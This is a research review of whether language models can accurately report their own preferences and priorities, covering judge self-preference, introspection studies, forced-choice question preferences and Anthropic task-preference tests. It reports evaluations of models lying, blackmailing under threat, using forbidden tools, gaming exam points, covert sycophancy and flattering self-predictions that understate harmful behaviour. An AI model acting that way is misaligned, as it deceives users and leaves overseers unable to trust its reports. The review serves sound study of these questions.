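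Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and then all ten scored the resulting 300 sets on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores, led by Kimi K2.6 with a gap of 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raises it to 0.18, though this was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the bias to vary between judges. The bias varied a lot, so some models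 may still favour their own choices.

A label had a clearer effect. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher when the prompt called a set "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", whether or not the label was true. In the invented chat, the model's questions appear in its own earlier reply, which may have the same effect as the "your own selection" label. That would probably raise all five scores, so it wouldn't explain why B beat E (on users' needs), but it could give all five an unfair advantage over any questions the user added.

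### Testing for self-preference with a mixed pool

A researcher can test whether a model favours its own questions if the fixed pool also includes questions by people and other models on the same subjects. A separate model rewrites every question in one style and at a similar length. Length matters because doubling the length of an answer to the doctors' questions was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The tested model and several outside judges score each question in a new chat, without seeing who wrote it.

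The rewriting model should not be related to any of the judges, because a Claude judge, for example, may favour Claude's style more than other judges do. Chae and colleagues repeated their label experiment with research proposals rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5, although one of the judges was Claude Opus 4.7. Proposals again received higher overall scores when they were labelled as the judge's own, by about 0.2 points out of 10. The outside judges should also come from several companies, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

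Suppose that the original, unedited questions receive these invented average scores:

| Who wrote the questions | Tested model | Outside judges |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Other models | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| People | 7.3 | 7.4 |

The tested model scores its own questions 1.5 points above people's, but the outside judges also put them 0.6 points ahead. Subtracting gives

$$(8.8-7.3)-(8.0-7.4)=0.9$$

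so 0.9 points remain as possible self-preference. Compared with other models' questions, the same calculation gives 0.5. Subtracting in this way corrects for a strict or lenient judge, and for any difference in quality that the outside judges can detect. If the 0.9 falls to 0.2 after the rewriting, most of it came from the wording. The effect of wording may be smaller here than in the medical study, since a ten-word question has much less room for style than a page of advice.

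Whatever remains after the rewriting may come from the subjects of the questions. The researcher can check this with the questions on suffering that people wrote. If the tested model also scores those unusually high compared with the outside judges, its high score for B probably has more to do with suffering than with who wrote the question. The model could still be rating such questions highly without preferring to work on them, so the researcher should repeat the test with each of the three requests. If the model favoured questions on suffering only when asked what it would like to work on, a high rating of their quality would not explain the result.

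## Whether a model can report its own priorities

A model can accurately report its preferences only if it can tell what they are, however clearly a user asks. People can do this to some extent. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. A language model would have the equivalent, *privileged self-knowledge*, if its reports about itself predicted its behaviour better than an outsider with the same information could.

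A correct report is not enough to show that a model knows its own priorities. Suppose a model says it would rather work on question B (on suffering) than question E (on users' needs), and then picks B eight times in ten. Someone familiar with a few chatbots might have guessed the same. The model has learned from a lot of text about AI assistants, so it could also be guessing, by describing a typical assistant in the first person. Such guesses would be right wherever the model is typical, but they would miss any priority that sets it apart, which is probably what the user hoped to learn.

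Something similar seems to have happened when models reported their own sampling temperature. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work which found that the answer followed the sentence's style. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a related finding that models are no better at predicting their own temperature than other models'.

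### Asking about AI in general instead

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge on a much larger scale. They used twelve model entries: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measured what these models do:

- treat people differently by age, race or sex in decisions such as loans
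- use a forbidden tool under pressure
- answer exam questions correctly
- drop a correct answer when the user disagrees
- pick a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- break an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- hand that customer over to a human
- lie under pressure
- resort to blackmail or similar harm when their goals are under threat

Each evaluation has many conditions, which in the one on user disagreement are exam subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model dropped a correct answer when the user disagreed, and asked the model in how many of 100 such situations it would do so. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A model can therefore score well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if all its predictions are too low. A model that predicts the same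 rate for every subject scores zero.

The main control was a *generic-subject control*, which asks the same question about capable AI agents in general instead of "you". Blandfort and Pawar also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model. These are the average correlations:

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
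|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

If a model has privileged knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should be the best predictor, but they were the worst in both rows. With the exact items, the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval makes it unlikely that asking about "you" improved the correlation by more than about 0.03.

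Comparing the +0.35 with the +0.24 overstates the problem, because the +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual mistakes, while the +0.24 comes from one model at a time. A fairer comparison is whether each model's answers about itself fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. They fitted both almost equally well, at +0.27 for its own behaviour and +0.25 for other models'.

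That comparison also helps with an objection to the generic-subject control. A model asked about AI agents in general might use itself as the example, so both answers would draw on self-knowledge. Preliminary data on exam questions give this some support, since models' predictions about another named model fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Equal scores for "you" and "AI agents in general" therefore don't rule out self-knowledge. But if the answers drew on much of it, they should fit the model's own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour.

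A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. To estimate how much there was to know, Blandfort and Pawar took the correlation $r_{\text{pool}}$ between a model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates. They compared it with $c$, the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows:

$$\text{share specific to the model}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

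If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The actual estimates ranged from about 4% for exam knowledge to about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Finding no self-knowledge about exams is therefore weak evidence that models lack it. The airline result is also inconclusive because it rests on only seven conditions and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation. The evaluation of demographic bias is a better test because about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model and the models saw each decision in full. Predictions about "you" and about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

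The predictions that models made about themselves from the exact items still had some predictive value after the researchers accounted for how other models behave, with a partial correlation of +0.12. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from careful reading of the items, which might reveal differences that the average of the other models misses.

Giving a model records of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached +0.28. The average of other models' measured behaviour was the most accurate predictor, at +0.53, and it required no answers from the tested model. The frontier models' plain self-reports were not significantly more accurate than the smaller models', though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

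*Strangers to Themselves* covers how often models do certain things, mostly harmful ones, and does not test rankings of questions. A model has little reason to deny an interest in mathematics, so it may report such an interest more accurately than a tendency to lie. But the basic problem still applies, because a model can describe what AI assistants typically find interesting instead of what interests it.

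### The flattering shift

Models consistently predicted more favourable results when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves from a description alone. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

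The most striking case was the use of forbidden tools under pressure. The models predicted 0% for themselves in every condition, but among those that ever used such a tool, the average rate was about 42%. (Three of the twelve entries never did so in the test, and for them the denial was accurate.)

The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. In the evaluation where a model could earn points by picking wrong exam answers, predictions about "you" were 2 points too low on average, while predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points for "you" and 27 for AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general removes most of the overall understatement but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate.

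Models generally seem to treat "would you" as a request for their policy and the question about a typical assistant as a request for an estimate. In a further test with the six smaller models, 72% of the predictions about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% of those about a typical assistant. Similarly, when a user asks which questions matter to the model, it may put B first because it is flattering to appear to care about suffering, as an assistant ought to.

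Paired comparison predicted models' behaviour better than plain self-report. When models saw two situations and chose the one where they were more likely to act in a given way, their choices correlated with their behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for stated rates. One reason is that the model doesn't have to admit to a specific rate when it compares two situations. On forbidden tools, the correlation rose from zero to +0.21. But it also rose from +0.06 to +0.29 on exam knowledge, where there is nothing to admit, so relative judgements may be easier. The higher correlation is a further argument for comparing questions in pairs, although it could still come from general knowledge of AI assistants.

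### Signs of self-knowledge

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further on a set of examples) to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The second model still predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model itself did, which they took as a sign of privileged access.

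That advantage has other possible explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related argument, that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. The result has also been hard to extend. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how they would respond to altered prompts. Neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model did after training on the same data.

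Even if the advantage is real, it may be narrow. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out its reply to the hypothetical prompt and then report a feature of it. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training and found that it didn't extend to general tendencies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on features of single replies rose from 46% to 74%, but its predictions of how often it would behave in certain ways barely improved, from +0.18 to +0.19.

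For a list of questions, this suggests asking the model which of two specific questions it would choose. A model may only need to begin making the choice to report whether it would choose B or D. Reporting its highest priority would require information about how it chooses across many situations, which a single reply may not contain.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more recent support for self-knowledge. It compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models all came from other families, so the similarity argument applies here too.

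Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, tested whether models can describe newly acquired habits. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without naming it. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. In an example quoted in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to write insecure code stated, "The code I write is insecure." A typical assistant wouldn't say that, so general knowledge of AI assistants can't easily explain it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such self-descriptions shift when further training corrects the behaviour.

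### Reporting priorities that researchers trained in

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini priorities of known strength, then asked the models to report them. The reports they asked for were closer to a ranking with scores than to a broad label such as "risk-seeking".

The models chose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase or decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Five attributes described each option, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. A character always preferred the option with the higher total:

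$$U(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,o_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, and $o_i$ is how much of that attribute the option has, on a common scale. In an invented example with only two attributes, Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and floor area a weight of −30. A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for area scores $72-15=57$. One with 0.4 for light and 0.1 for area scores $32-3=29$, so Macbeth chooses the first.

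The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character and never showed it the intended weights. They then had it make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In new chats where the model couldn't see its earlier choices, they asked how heavily it weighted each attribute. Its reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

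This is a direct test of reported priorities because the researchers knew what a correct report would be, whereas nobody knows what score B ought to get. The weights were also random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the new weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

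Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For people, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80. Before that training, a correlation of 0.54 meant the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a single reported weight could be far off.

Another limit of the study is that its models reported the preferences of characters they were imitating, which may not work like any preferences of their own. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to report accurately as a side effect, without introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that stored self-knowledge is different from observing a decision as it happens. This distinction matters for theories of introspection but less for users, who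 only need reports that reliably match the model's choices.

The study also didn't compare the model's reports with estimates by an outsider who had the same information. Anyone who saw the model's choices could estimate the weights from them, as the researchers did. The reports were more accurate than common sense, but they may not have been more accurate than an outsider's estimate.

The models also made choices for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into them, which is closer to a chatbot scoring its own questions. Their reports correlated with these choices at 0.46 and 0.40, rising to 0.71 and 0.70 after the training in reporting. Much of this agreement could come from common sense, because a model may use the same assumption, such as that most people want more space, both to choose and to report.

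A follow-up gives some reason to suspect this. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest reported the characters' preferences better than chance before being trained on them, and the researchers suggest that common sense explains this.

The follow-up also shows that accurate choices can come well before accurate reports. After training on random weights, models of every size chose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended weights and weights in use. Only the largest began to report those weights accurately. In a separate run with the largest model, the gap closed late:

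| Stage of training | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues link the improvement to a change inside the network that lets choices and reports draw on the same information. At step 1,000, the model already had fairly consistent priorities for each character, but its answers to questions about them would have been poor. A low score for C (on mathematical proof) is therefore weak evidence that the model gives C a low priority.

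### Applying the control to the pool of questions

To apply the generic-subject control to the running example, a researcher has the model make two sets of paired comparisons over the same pool of questions. In the first set, the researcher asks, "Which of these two questions would you rather work on?" In the second, the researcher asks which of the two a typical capable AI assistant would rather work on, and keeps everything else the same. The researcher also needs to know which questions the model chooses when it must then work on them, and which questions other models choose.

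These invented figures show how often each question wins, averaged over its five opponents:

| Question | Model says it would choose | Model says AI assistants would choose | Model chooses | Other models choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (suffering) | 80% | 82% | 62% | 64% |
| D (AI safety) | 60% | 66% | 50% | 53% |
| A (consciousness) | 65% | 50% | 44% | 52% |
| C (mathematical proof) | 55% | 40% | 74% | 54% |
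| F (preventing wars) | 30% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| E (users' needs) | 10% | 18% | 28% | 31% |

The model's answers about itself correlate with its choices at 0.69. Its answers about AI assistants in general correlate with those choices at 0.50, and other models' choices correlate with them at 0.79, so the 0.69 may not reflect good self-knowledge. B is the model's top answer about itself, but the model expects nearly the same of any assistant, so the user learns almost nothing about this model in particular from that answer.

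C and A are more informative. According to the model's self-report, it would choose each of them 15 points more often than a typical assistant would. Its choices support the claim about C, which it picks 20 points more often than other models do, but not the claim about A, which it picks 8 points less often. A user who saw only the stated preferences could not have known which claim the choices supported.

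Blandfort and Pawar used a similar check across whole evaluations. For each condition, they subtracted a model's answer about AI assistants from its answer about itself, and subtracted other models' average behaviour from its own. If the model has self-knowledge, the two differences should be correlated, but the correlations they found were all close to zero. In the invented table the correlation is 0.46. With six questions, it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant; with 20 questions, the threshold would be about 0.44.

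Matching answers about "you" and about AI assistants don't show that the model lacks self-knowledge. The model may be a typical assistant, or it may have used itself as its example of one. Comparing its choices with those of other models helps separate these cases. If its choices are unusual and neither set of answers reflects that, the model has failed to report a priority that its choices reveal.

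## Which questions models choose when they must answer them

A model can say it would rather work on B (on suffering) than on C (on mathematical proof) without giving anything up. In all three of their forced-choice experiments, Wang and colleagues required the model to name one of two questions and then answer it. This gives the request a definite meaning, because the model is choosing what to do rather than judging which question is better or more important. Features of the answer can also affect the choice, such as its length, its difficulty, or the risk of telling the user something unwelcome.

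### Whether answering is a cost to a model

The economics experiments behind this design pay people for their choices, which works because people are already known to want money. A model's only stake is the task itself, so having to answer gives it a reason to choose truthfully only if it already prefers some tasks to others. The researchers are trying to find out whether it does.

The model also writes its letter before any of the answer, so the work of answering can affect the choice only if the model anticipates it. *Social Priors* takes the choice directly from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token, before the model has done any of the task. In their experiment on work assignments, Wang and colleagues cut replies off after 300 tokens to save money. As they point out, the models didn't know this when they chose, so it shouldn't have changed their choices.

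Another of their experiments gives some evidence that models do take the work into account. Each model made 900 choices between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, and had to complete the version it chose. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before replying, and 0.58 among the nine that never do, which was not statistically significant.

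We would expect these choices from a model that avoids dull work, but also from one that was trained on many complaints about dull work and picks what a person would pick. The second model might make the same choices even if it never had to do the task.

Two further tests could help. One is to run the same pairs with and without the requirement to answer, which Wang and colleagues didn't do. The other is to reverse the consequence by telling the model that it must answer whichever question it doesn't name. A model that picks B because it prefers to answer B should now name C. If it still names B, it is probably picking the question that sounds more important.

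### The 200 questions and the models' choices

Wang and colleagues began with 537,360 questions from Quora. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 40,000 of them by what the asker wanted, then removed those it classified as harmful or unsuitable. A person selected 20 of the remaining 34,405 for each of nine categories: concept explanations, troubleshooting, how-to questions, comparisons, factual look-ups, hypothetical scenarios, relationship advice, recommendations and ethical judgements.

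The tenth category is "leisure" questions. Each of the 20 models wrote 20 essays on topics of its choice, and Llama 3.3 70B then invented questions that could have prompted such essays. All the models chose from the same 20 leisure questions, so the questions don't represent any one model's free writing.

Each of the 20 groups contains one question from every category. Ten questions make 45 pairs, so each model made 900 choices, and its score for each category is based on 180 of them. For nearly every model, leisure questions ranked first, often by hundreds of Elo points, followed by concept explanations and troubleshooting. Recommendations and ethical judgements had strongly negative scores in all 20 models.

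B, "How can suffering best be reduced?", is hard to place because it could count as a how-to question or as an ethical judgement, and the models didn't favor these two types equally. A model could also call B the most important question on its list and still avoid it for the same reason it avoids ethical judgements in general.

A second analysis covered 514 questions and 15 features, such as how well written a question is. It used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. These are the effects averaged over all the models, with the win rates they imply for two questions that are otherwise alike:

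| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| It is obscene | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Answering carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| A good answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |

The figure for obscenity rests on few examples, because 94% of the labels for that feature were "none".

All 20 models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this *covert sycophancy*. They suggest that training on human feedback used to produce models that flattered users, and now produces models that avoid answering when the truth is unflattering. This goes somewhat further than the experiment, because the models could always choose another question, while a chatbot in ordinary use usually has only the one the user asked. A model that avoids such questions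 when given a choice may still answer them plainly when asked directly. To show sycophancy, researchers would need to test whether the models soften or dodge these answers when they have no alternative.

### Labels made by the models

The 20 models also labelled the 514 questions themselves, and the main analysis compares each model's choices with its own labels. This makes sense for testing whether a model avoids what it considers awkward. But a model could be reluctant to answer a question for some other reason, and that reluctance could also lead it to label the honest answer as unwelcome. In that case, the label wouldn't explain why the model avoided the question.

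The labels varied considerably between models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement averaged 0.57 across the features and was the same for unwelcome truths. When Wang and colleagues replaced each model's labels with the most common label among all 20, the main pattern remained, though the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.64. The effects differed most for explicit questions and unwelcome truths, where avoidance was stronger with each model's own labels. Wang and colleagues take this as further support for their finding, but it also fits with the labels partly recording reluctance. The finding that models avoid these questions seems fairly secure, but the size of the effect is much less certain. No people labelled these features, so the study doesn't show whether the people asking would find the answers unwelcome.

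### What the models wrote when free

The essay prompt was "Write about anything you want", with complete freedom of topic, format and style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). Memory was the most frequent theme (38 essays), followed by attention (28). Silence, stillness, imperfection and uncertainty were also common. Very few essays explained something or gave instructions, although that is most of what these models do for users.

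These themes are not good evidence of what models care about most, because a request for writing about anything at all often produces a reflective essay, a familiar genre for such requests. In a second experiment, each model had "free time" with a command line, web search and up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If Wang and colleagues had based the leisure questions on those sessions, many of the questions would have been about fractals.

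The setting matters for Claude Opus 4 as well. Anthropic's May 2025 *system card* for that model, a report on the tests it ran before release, describes letting two copies of the model talk freely to each other. In 90–100% of these conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Each copy was talking to another AI, which makes the subject an obvious one, so the result is weaker support for ranking question A, on consciousness, first than it may seem.

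### Whether style explains the leisure result

A model wrote all the leisure questions, and people wrote the other 180. In the feature analysis, models preferred well-written questions, so perhaps they chose the leisure questions for their style.

The way Wang and colleagues made the questions counts against the simplest version of this idea, that polish decided the choices. They told Llama to make each question sound like a real person typing on Quora, showed it eight real examples, and varied the grammar and capitalisation at random. One generated question, written without capitals, was about why scientists are only now finding out so much about fungi. The person selecting the real questions rejected any with grammatical problems or unclear phrasing, so a preference for polish should have favoured the real ones.

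Subtler differences could still matter. Llama's casual questions may retain phrasing that other models find familiar, much as judges sometimes favour text in their own style. A question invented to fit an existing essay also comes with a guarantee that a model can write at length about it, whereas a real person's question may lack necessary details. To separate the subject from the writer, the study would need two more kinds of question:

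| Who wrote the question | Subject from the free essays | Ordinary subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 leisure questions | Missing |
| People | Missing | 180 Quora questions |

Researchers could easily fill the top-right cell by giving Llama ordinary answers about broken printers or good restaurants and having it invent the questions. If models also choose these questions over the real ones, much of the leisure effect comes from the way Llama writes. For the bottom-left cell, people could write questions about memory or silence without seeing Llama's. Wang and colleagues have released the leisure questions and the models' replies, so anyone could also check whether the two Llama models preferred the leisure questions more strongly than the other models did.

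Even if the subject explains the preference, "leisure" may be the wrong name for it. Questions about silence or fungi rarely carry much risk of harm, and honest answers to them are unlikely to upset anyone. Both features made models more likely to choose a question, so a model could favour these questions because they are safe rather than because they are contemplative. The study does not estimate how far leisure questions would still lead after accounting for such features.

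### Agreement between models

Wang and colleagues compared the models' orderings of the ten categories and found a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Much of this agreement comes from the highest and lowest categories. If two models agreed only on the top category and the bottom two, and ordered the other seven at random, their correlation would still average about 0.66. Agreement on individual questions was lower, with a median correlation of 0.63.

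Models agreed even less when choosing between work assignments, which were 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic assignments from different occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, while real estate, retail and finance had negative scores. The median correlation between models was 0.53 for the nine sectors and 0.46 for individual tasks. More capable models agreed mostly with one another, as did the weaker ones.

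Models share a preference for leisure questions, so, as with the lists of questions, this preference is weak evidence about any one model. It would be more informative if one model liked giving relationship advice far more than the others did and the preference held up in repeated comparisons.

### Coherence and capability

More capable models made more coherent choices among the questions. Their choices less often formed cycles, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67.

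Position bias accounts for some of this. Each pair appeared in a random order, so a model that always chose the first option would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples, just as random choices would. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with a position bias of at least 200 Elo points, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation was −0.43, which was not statistically significant with 14 models. For work assignments, leaving out the seven most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which was not distinguishable from zero.

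Wang and colleagues regard the results for all the models as more representative, since a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a model's single answer, but less helpful for someone studying priorities, because a researcher can estimate position bias and remove its effect but can't do the same for preferences that really conflict. Four of the six models left out of the question analysis were among the six least capable, so the original trend partly reflects weak models that often chose by position.

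More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51 on the questions. This may be much the same finding as the one on coherence, because larger gaps between options make chance preference cycles less likely. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues, who compared stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

### Whether training explains the preferences

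Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoided it. The preference for reflecting on abstract subjects has little obvious connection to what post-training rewards, and nothing in training clearly explains the dislike of real estate.

These arguments show, at most, that no developer intended the preferences, which could still be side effects of training. If the people or programs marking replies rewarded thoughtful, fluent prose, a model could learn to favour requests that let it write that way. Pretraining could also contribute, since people write about tedium with dislike and about memory with affection. Some of the other preferences, including those for helpful answers and against harmful ones, look much as one would expect from post-training. Wang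 and colleagues themselves trace covert sycophancy to training on human feedback.

The most direct test would be to run the choices on *base models*, which have had pretraining but not post-training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which stage produced a preference without testing base models. Nair and Wang compared small models before and after post-training in their study of short and long answers, so a similar comparison is possible for at least some models. A base model might not follow the instruction to choose and answer, but researchers could still compare the probabilities it gives to the two option letters. If it already favoured the leisure questions, post-training could not be the main cause of that preference.

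Wang and colleagues also compare the preferences to individual people's private tastes. The comparison is a little odd, given how often the 20 models agreed. The study had no human participants, and many people might also prefer writing about memory to recommending a phone.

### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Wang and colleagues' design forces the model to answer one of two questions, so even a high-scoring question may be one the model would skip if it could. Anthropic addressed this in its tests of Claude Opus 4 by including options to do no task.

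The researchers generated tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact (positive, neutral or negative). They added "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing". Claude completed whichever of two tasks it preferred, and Anthropic calculated Elo ratings for the tasks over 75 rounds of comparisons. The average rating of the opt-out tasks served as the zero point.

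Claude's strongest preference was against harmful tasks. Of these, 87.2% rated below opting out, compared with only 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Of the positive and neutral tasks combined, 90% rated above opting out. Claude also preferred free choice to specific instructions and slightly preferred easier tasks.

The zero point is an improvement, but developers train chatbots to respond to requests, and a model may avoid "Do nothing" only because of this training. So a rating above opting out doesn't necessarily mean that Claude likes the task. Ratings below opting out are more informative because Claude chose to do nothing despite being trained to respond, though Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse harmful requests.

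Anthropic found no consistent preference for any topic or type of task, which seems to conflict with the large differences Wang and colleagues found between kinds of question. One possible reason is that Anthropic's tasks ranged from designing a water filter to developing a lethal virus, while Wang and colleagues had removed harmful questions. Removing them may have made smaller preferences easier to detect. Anthropic's own account is also slightly inconsistent. Anthropic writes in its overview that Claude preferred creative and philosophical interactions across several kinds of test, and four of the five highly rated tasks it prints are creative, but the ratings as a whole showed no such pattern.

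*Task Preferences*, an unofficial online summary of results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes pairwise comparisons over 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models tested, the best predictors of preference were separate ratings of a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency, meaning complex work with room to explore on its own.

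| Study | Material | Option to do nothing | Main preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 20 models | 200 questions | No | For leisure questions; against ethical judgements and recommendations |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Synthetic tasks of varying impact | Yes, as the zero point | Against harm; for free choice; slightly for easier tasks |
| *Task Preferences*, Claude Mythos Preview | 3,600 synthetic tasks | Not specified | For helpful, harmless, difficult tasks with more agency |

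Opus 4 tended to choose easier tasks, while Mythos Preview apparently tended to choose harder ones. The models may really differ, perhaps because a stronger model can complete more of the hard tasks, or the difference may come from the different sets of tasks they were given. Finding out would require giving both models the same set.

*Section 5* of the same summary reports that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with representations of emotion inside the model. This makes it less likely that the preferences exist only in the wording of its replies, but training could have shaped both the representations and the preferences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, thezvi found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2.

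The same company trains these models and tests their preferences, which worries some readers. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on a later model's welfare assessment, interprets the earlier Opus 4.7 as giving approved answers about its preferences and experiences, and warns against training a model to say that it is content. Tests that require a model to carry out its choice are harder to pass with words alone, but training can shape choices too. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic cautions that such results are sensitive to the model's training and says it isn't confident that they reveal anything about the model's welfare. Still, Anthropic cited one of these results, Opus 4's consistent aversion to harm, when it explained why it would let models leave some potentially distressing conversations.

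In the running example, an opt-out could be a third choice, "answer neither". *Social Priors* also offers an opt-out and fixes its value at zero. It presents the same tasks as something a user needs, something the model does for its own interest, or something nobody will read. Doing the same with B would help separate a wish to answer the question from a wish to help whoever asked it. If the model usually chose B over E (on users' needs) when a user wanted the answer, but chose neither when nobody would read it, its preference for B would have more to do with being useful than with suffering.

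## Whether a stated ranking predicts other behaviour

Suppose the model repeatedly ranks question B, which is about suffering, first, and also picks B when it must answer the question it chooses. Both results are about questions, but a user who reads B's rank as a sign of what the model cares about probably also expects, for instance, that the model will give suffering extra weight when it advises someone, makes a decision or does a job.

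Researchers have tested in three ways whether a model's stated ranking predicts its other behaviour. They check whether its abstract ranking agrees with its choices in concrete dilemmas, whether the ranking affects the help it gives on other tasks, and whether the model works harder when good work would bring about something it ranks highly. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

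### Choices in concrete dilemmas

*Mind the Gap* tested 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, both in the abstract and in written dilemmas. An earlier study by Chiu and colleagues drew these values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. For each of 24 models, a value's abstract score was the share of its paired comparisons it won.

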